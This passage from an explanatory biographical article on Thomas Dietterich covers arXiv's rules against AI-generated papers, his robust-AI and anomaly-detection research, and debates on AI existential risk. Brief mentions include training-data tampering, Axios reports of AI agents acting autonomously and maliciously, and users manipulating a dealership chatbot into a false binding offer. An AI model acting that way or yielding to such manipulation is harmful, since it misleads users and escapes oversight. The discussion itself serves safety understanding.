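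Two months later, Sigurðsson described a milder penalty than the one in the original post. Authors can ask for reinstatement after the suspension, and arXiv will require their papers to be peer reviewed first "in a number of cases", depending on what they did. It usually drops this condition after three peer-reviewed papers.

Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, doubted that arXiv could enforce the rule. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), he cited a study co-written by Ginsparg that found nearly 150,000 hallucinated references in papers posted to four preprint servers in 2025. At that rate, thousands of papers a year on arXiv alone would qualify for a ban. Staff would have to judge each case and handle appeals. If they pursued only a few cases, the rule would do little to deter careless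 authors.

Anna Abalkina of the Free University of Berlin welcomed the ban in the same article, because research has many rules and few ways of enforcing them. In Abalkina's view, it is aimed mainly at paper mills, businesses that produce papers for sale, and legitimate authors can still appeal. The narrow standard of evidence also helps, because anyone can check whether a reference exists, while proving that an LLM wrote a well-edited paragraph is close to impossible. arXiv uses software to find suspect papers, and readers can report those it misses. But Sigurðsson admits such tools take a lot of work to test and soon go out of date.

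It is hard to tell how often arXiv has used the penalty. 澎湃新闻 (2026), a Chinese news outlet, summarised reporting by *Nature* in which Sigurðsson said that arXiv had banned a group of authors in May over hallucinated references. Neither that summary nor CERN Courier gives a number, so whether arXiv is catching most of the papers Richardson had in mind or only a handful cannot be determined.

When arXiv enforces the ban, it typically holds all co-authors responsible, provided they agreed to be on the paper. In a team of four or five, everyone is therefore liable even if only one of them used the LLM. This is harsh on a junior co-author who trusted a colleague's bibliography, but a weaker rule would let teams blame whichever member had least to lose. Sigurðsson says that adding people without their knowledge is serious misconduct, which arXiv would generally refer to their institutions. In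 physics, where a collaboration can have thousands of members, arXiv would instead leave it to the collaboration to find and punish whoever posted the paper, and might suspend that person as well.

Richardson also worried more broadly about gatekeeping. arXiv's stated mission is to share research quickly and freely, not to judge its quality. Yet in computer science, having a paper on arXiv has become a mark of status, which gives people a reason to post bad ones. The ban largely avoids this problem because it punishes authors for not checking their work, whatever the merit of their ideas. The third policy is harder to defend in that way.

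### Two papers a month

Since 1 October 2026 each person has been able to submit only two new papers per calendar month, in any subject, with at most three active submissions at a time. Kat Boboris announced the policy on arXiv's blog. The figures in Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, show how quickly the volume had grown:

| Month | Submissions |
|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 |
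| September 2024 | 20,569 |
| September 2026 | 40,363 |

The first doubling took about eight years and the second took two. Submissions in September 2026 also led to almost 9,000 support tickets, roughly one for every four or five papers, up from about one for every seven in 2023. The number of moderators rose from 205 to nearly 300 over the same period, while monthly submissions more than doubled.

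The load is uneven among the nearly 300 people who handle about 1,000 papers a day. The average is three or four papers each, a few minutes' work at a minute per paper. But submissions to the AI category grew more than sixfold in two years, while other categories roughly doubled, and a doubtful paper takes much longer than a good one. In October almost 4,000 papers were waiting to appear.

Dietterich defended the cap in a statement quoted by Gault (2026). He said that "a relatively small proportion of authors" were submitting many low-quality papers and taking up a disproportionate share of the moderators' time. He called this unfair to people with good papers, who could wait days or weeks as a result. Before the cap, moderators had decided case by case whether to limit someone's submissions.

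In a blog post titled *arXiv Is Killing Itself So AI Doesn't Have To*, Avasthi (2026) asks why arXiv should limit everyone if a few authors are the problem. The cap counts only the person who submits, so a paper mill can keep changing submitters. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to do the same. Avasthi thinks the cap will instead hurt a student posting thesis chapters or a laboratory that finishes three papers at once. Rejected papers also count towards the cap, so a moderator's mistake can use up half of a submitter's monthly limit.

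Boboris answers that nobody yet knows what a normal rate of writing is. Before LLMs, there was a practical limit to how many papers one person could produce, and anyone far above it stood out. Boboris calls the cap a "stopgap" while arXiv works out new norms and improves its tools. Others doubt that the cap hinders honest researchers much. Siddhesh Zādéy of Columbia University told *Nature* that even two preprints a month is a lot of work, according to 澎湃新闻. SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, already allows only one paper a week.

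Avasthi objects more fundamentally that arXiv now asks for polished, significant work, when preprint servers exist to let authors decide what is ready to share. A negative result or a single figure with its data might help another laboratory long before a full paper would. arXiv's defenders can reply that moderators always turned some papers away, and that a queue of thousands also keeps research from its readers. Still, the cap limits good and bad papers alike, while the rules on reviews and hallucinated references are at least meant to block only the bad ones.

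The cap did not bring the total down in its first month. arXiv received 42,152 submissions in October, another record, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Submissions had already jumped by September from around 30,000 a month between March and July, and October's total was about 4% higher than September's. The slower growth could mean that the cap had some effect, but one month is too little to tell. Ginsparg had told Data & Society, when arXiv was receiving 26,000 submissions a month, that the surge came mainly from new submitters rather than long-standing contributors. A cap does not reduce submissions from thousands of newcomers with one paper each. arXiv had tried to deal with them in January 2026, when it stopped accepting an academic email address as sufficient proof that a new author was qualified.

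Avasthi would rather have software do more of the checking, for example by recomputing a paper's statistics from its data, and would give faster treatment to authors who supply their data and code. Dietterich agrees at least that LLMs could help. He said in October that arXiv was testing some LLM-based moderation methods but was still far from using them.

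## What has he done as a leader of AI societies, and what does he say about AI's risks?

Dietterich led conferences and societies long before he chaired a section of arXiv. According to Oregon State University, he co-chaired the technical programme of the 1990 national AI conference, AAAI-90. He was programme chair of the Neural Information Processing Systems conference (NIPS, now NeurIPS) in 2000 and general chair in 2001. He was also the founding president of the International Machine Learning Society, from 2001 to 2008 according to AIhub (2019). The society runs the conference that grew out of the 1980 workshop at Carnegie Mellon. Dietterich remembers the people behind that workshop and those behind NIPS as two separate communities, and he held senior posts in both.

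### President of AAAI

Dietterich was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society in AI, from 2014 to 2016. Well-known people, mostly from outside computer science, had begun to warn that AI could threaten humanity's survival, and as AAAI president he was an obvious person to respond. He signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on dangers from powerful technologies, which called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". More than 8,000 people signed it. The institute lists him second among prominent signatories, with his AAAI title.

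In January 2015, during AAAI's first winter conference, Dietterich published a blog post with Eric Horvitz, a former AAAI president who had been a fellow student at Stanford. *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich and Horvitz, 2015) described how much of daily life already depended on AI, then discussed fears about it. That October they made a fuller argument in *Rise of Concerns About AI*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*.

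The article urges computer scientists to concentrate on five kinds of near-term risk:

- **Bugs.** It is hard to guarantee the behaviour of a program that learned what to do from data.
- **Cyberattacks.** An intruder who tampers with the training data can change how a system behaves.
- **The "Sorcerer's Apprentice".** A self-driving car told to get to the airport as quickly as possible might drive at 125 mph.
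- **Shared control.** Pilots who take over from an autopilot may not understand the situation they have inherited, and investigators have linked accidents to this.
- **Economic effects.** Automation may be partly responsible for the growing gap between output per person and median wages.

Dietterich and Horvitz suggested addressing the first risk with a second process that monitors the system and steps in when the system's behaviour departs from what the designer intended. For the third risk, they wanted systems that work out what people mean and stop to "ask for directions" when unsure.

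### Known and unknown unknowns

Dietterich turned these concerns into a research programme in his 2016 presidential address. *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2017) argued that people were starting to use AI where mistakes could kill, as in cars, surgery, power grids and weapons, and that the technology was not ready. He thought a treaty banning autonomous weapons would be the safer course. He called the technology that was still needed robust AI. His later talk *What High-Reliability Human Organizations can Teach Us about Robust Artificial Intelligence* defined a robust system as one that stays "safe and successful" despite errors in its models, failed sensors, operators' mistakes, cyberattacks and changes in the world.

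In the address, Dietterich distinguishes two kinds of ignorance. A known unknown is something the system represents as uncertain, such as which of several listed diseases a patient has. An unknown unknown is missing from the system's model, such as a disease that nobody has described. A programmer can list many conditions for a car to start, including fuel and a charged battery, but will probably leave out "there is no potato in the tail pipe". Even if somebody could write a complete model, it would not be desirable, because a more complex model needs more data to reach the same accuracy.

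Researchers already had good methods for handling known unknowns. Planning programs usually maximise the average result, but a conservation policy can score well on average even if the species dies out a quarter of the time. A more cautious program maximises the average of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 10% (the conditional value at risk). In Dietterich's illustration, this raised that average from 3.06 to 3.94 but also eliminated many of the best results.

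This kind of caution also protects against errors in the model. Suppose an adversary can make any course of events up to ten times as likely as the model predicts, provided the probabilities still add up to 1. The most harmful choice is to multiply the probability of the worst tenth of outcomes by ten, which raises it to 1. The expected result is then the average of that worst tenth. A policy that maximises this average is therefore the best defence against such an adversary, as Chow and colleagues proved in 2015. However, the method gives no protection against events the model leaves out, because their probability is zero and multiplying it by ten leaves it at zero.

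### Noticing the unfamiliar

Dietterich had run into that problem in his insect project. His group trained a program to sort images of stream insects into 54 groups, and it correctly classified about 90% of test images. But real samples also contain leaves, twigs and other species, and the program had to assign every image to one of the 54 groups. When the researchers let it reject images it classified with low confidence, it still rejected 20% of the insects that belonged to those groups and accepted 20% of everything else as if it did.

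As a remedy, he proposed putting an anomaly detector in front of the classifier. The detector scores how much each input differs from the training data, for example by measuring its distance from the nearest training example. If the score is above a chosen threshold, the system makes no prediction and can refer the input to a person. Otherwise, the classifier makes its prediction.

Setting the threshold involves a trade-off. In one test at Oregon State, researchers trained a detector on the letters A and B and then showed it the whole alphabet. To miss fewer than 5% of the new letters, it had to reject half of the As and Bs. Dietterich said this left a lot of room for improvement.

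In *AI in Open Worlds* (2024), he reported that deep neural networks had made the problem harder. One experiment used a network trained on 80 classes of image but not on another 20. The researchers measured how often a detector gave a random image from the 20 new classes a higher anomaly score than a random image from the original 80, so guessing would score 0.5. Two distance-based methods, applied to the features the network had learned, scored 0.51 and 0.44. A simpler method, based only on how strongly the network favours its top class, scored 0.72.

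Dietterich and Alex Guyer proposed an explanation called the familiarity hypothesis in 2022. It holds that a network not trained on elephants gives a picture of one low scores for every class because it finds few of the features it has learned to detect, not because it reacts to the trunk and tusks. To test this, they blurred the object in each picture, left the background sharp and recorded which features changed. Most of the top class's score came from features that detect parts of the object and count in favour of that class, as the hypothesis predicts.

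If the hypothesis is right, the simpler method has a serious weakness. A network trained to recognize elephants would still classify an elephant with wings as an elephant, because no familiar feature is missing. It would also wrongly flag an ordinary elephant half hidden behind a tree. Dietterich expects models trained on far more data to help, since they have features for many more things, but he warns that what they have learned may be unreliable.

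### Learning from air traffic control

No detector will catch everything, so Dietterich also looked at how people run dangerous systems safely. His published proposal, *Robust artificial intelligence and robust human organizations*, drew on the work of Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, who had studied teams with very few accidents in fields such as air traffic control and nuclear power.

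These organisations assume that their systems can fail in ways nobody has yet seen, and treat every near miss as a sign that something is wrong. They resist simple explanations, keep close track of what is happening, and practise improvising. In a crisis, whoever can solve the problem takes charge, regardless of rank.

Dietterich wants AI to help with this work, which he says only people do today. One task is to detect near misses, which is hard when no rule was broken. Suppose a self-driving car must stay two metres from pedestrians. A pedestrian sees it coming and jumps clear, and the car's log shows a gap of more than two metres. To recognise the near miss, the system has to work out what would have happened if the pedestrian had stood still.

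The proposal depends on people as much as on software, because a near-miss detector is of little use to a company that ignores its warnings. Dietterich notes that systems tend to move closer to the limits of safe operation as budgets and staff shrink.

### What he has said about existential risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Dietterich made his bluntest statement about it in March 2015. A university press release, *Artificial intelligence systems more apt to fail than to destroy* (Stauth, 2015), paraphrased his view that self-aware machines trying to exterminate humans were "more science fiction than scientific fact". It quoted him directly as saying that the biggest risk was that the algorithms "may not always work".

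In the same release, he also welcomed Elon Musk's $10 million donation to the Future of Life Institute for safety research and called the attention "long-overdue". The institute later recommended $200,000 for his work on anomaly detection, according to Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich*.

In their more careful October 2015 article, Dietterich and Horvitz discussed the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which an AI designs a better AI, which designs a better one still. They thought this ran counter to what computer scientists know about complexity, because some problems need so much computation that no algorithm can solve them quickly. But they allowed that self-design might still produce "significant jumps" in ability. They also wrote that an autonomous system with access to weapons or financial markets "would not need to be particularly intelligent" to be dangerous. They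 wanted researchers to keep studying loss of control even if the risk seemed very small and far off.

Some readers missed that last part. A forum post accused the January version of downplaying existential risk, but the post's title has since been replaced with "(misleading title removed)".

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, rates the danger higher. In undated slides on the Future of Life Institute's website, he agrees that few researchers believe superintelligence is imminent. But he argues that breakthroughs are hard to predict, so if there is a non-negligible possibility of superintelligence in the medium term, people should work on the problem now.

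Russell's argument applies to any very capable system with a badly stated goal, whether or not it is self-aware. Dietterich and Horvitz themselves describe many superintelligence scenarios as variations on the Sorcerer's Apprentice. If the car that speeds to the airport and the machine that ends civilisation fail for the same reason, the difference between them is how capable the system is. The complexity argument gives limited comfort, because it implies that abilities have a ceiling but not that the ceiling is anywhere near human level.

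By 2026, some researchers thought the danger was close. Russell warned that companies were developing systems that could eventually overpower their creators (Fortune, 2026). Paul Christiano, who had long expected AI to develop gradually and safely, now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Semafor, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026). Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10% to 20% (Axios, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 2026).

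Dietterich does not appear to have published his own figure for the risk of extinction, or to have returned to the question in 2025 or 2026. His views from 2015 may not reflect what he thinks now.

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report series after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, to summarise the evidence on what advanced AI can do and what risks it poses. Dietterich was a Senior Adviser to the first full edition, by Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues (2025), and is one of 24 Senior Advisers to the second, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). The advisers comment on a draft, and the writers decide what to change. The second edition's advisers include both Hinton and Russell, and it carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of any individual adviser, so Dietterich's role is not enough to establish his own views on AI's risks.

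That edition found that AI systems in early 2026 could not cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Axios adds that AI agents have since acted autonomously and maliciously in ways that resemble the rogue AI some people fear. These incidents fit the 2015 article's warning about autonomous systems without careful oversight better than they fit its doubts about superintelligence.

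### A field in crisis

Dietterich gave his view of LLMs in the 2026 interview, when Mitchell asked him whether machine learning was over. He replied that it was "in a state of crisis" in Kuhn's sense, with unsolved problems piling up. Companies have scaled up statistical learning with enormous amounts of money, data and computing power, and he feels the result is "just not good enough".

His main complaint is that LLMs interpolate, filling in the gaps between their training examples, instead of learning general rules. For example, a program trained on the squares of the whole numbers from 1 to 10 can estimate the square of 5.5 by averaging the squares of 5 and 6. This gives 30.5, close to the true 30.25. But if the program can only use nearby examples, it can't usefully estimate the square of 100, while a program that has learned the rule gets 10,000. Around 1998 Dietterich asked the statistician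 Leo Breiman when it was safe to go beyond the data, and Breiman answered "don't".

Dietterich gives the example of chess, where he says LLMs can state the rules and judge whether a move is legal, but start making illegal moves when they play. He concedes that developers could train them to play properly. But it bothers him that a very small program can follow the rules perfectly, and LLMs have not learned that program from reading about the rules.

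AI's progress in mathematics is hard to reconcile with the strong form of this claim. According to the second edition of the safety report by Bengio and colleagues, leading systems have reached gold-medal standard on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The organisers set new problems every year, so a system cannot just repeat answers from its training data. Contestants must write full proofs and lose marks for gaps in their reasoning. Systems that do well can apply general rules correctly, over long chains of reasoning, to problems they have not seen before.

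The OpenAI and Google DeepMind systems that achieved gold-medal results in 2025 wrote their proofs in ordinary language, which a proof checker, a program that tests every step of a proof, cannot check. Their results therefore can't be explained, in Dietterich's defense, by saying that a proof checker lets a system make many bad guesses and keep the good one. His defenders could also call every new proof an interpolation between old ones, but then they could no longer use the term to predict what LLMs will fail to do.

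A narrower version of his diagnosis still holds, because success in mathematics does not show that a model will apply rules equally well elsewhere. Mathematics is unusually easy to train on, since a computer can check the answers. His other complaints are about things that proofs do not test. LLMs learn from all of Reddit and YouTube without assessing which sources deserve trust. They have trouble telling whether they had any relevant training data for a question. They may also not understand the consequences of what they say. For example, after users manipulated it, a car dealership's chatbot offered two cars for the price of one and called the deal legally binding.

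Dietterich hopes that methods that learn causes instead of correlations can fix this, since a causal relationship is more likely to hold in new conditions. He had recommended such methods in his presidential address ten years earlier.

### Honours

The US National Science Foundation named Dietterich a Presidential Young Investigator in 1987, two years after he joined Oregon State. AAAI elected him a Fellow in 1994, and he is also a Fellow of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. He became a Fellow of the Association for Computing Machinery in 2002 or 2003, depending on the biography; Oregon State gives 2003. He also received an award from the University of Illinois, where he earned his master's degree, in either 2016 or 2017, again depending on the biography. Both differences could be between the year of the announcement and the year of the ceremony.

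AAAI gave him its service award in 2022. In 2024 he received the Award for Research Excellence from the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, where he had presented his and Michalski's comparison of learning algorithms 45 years earlier.
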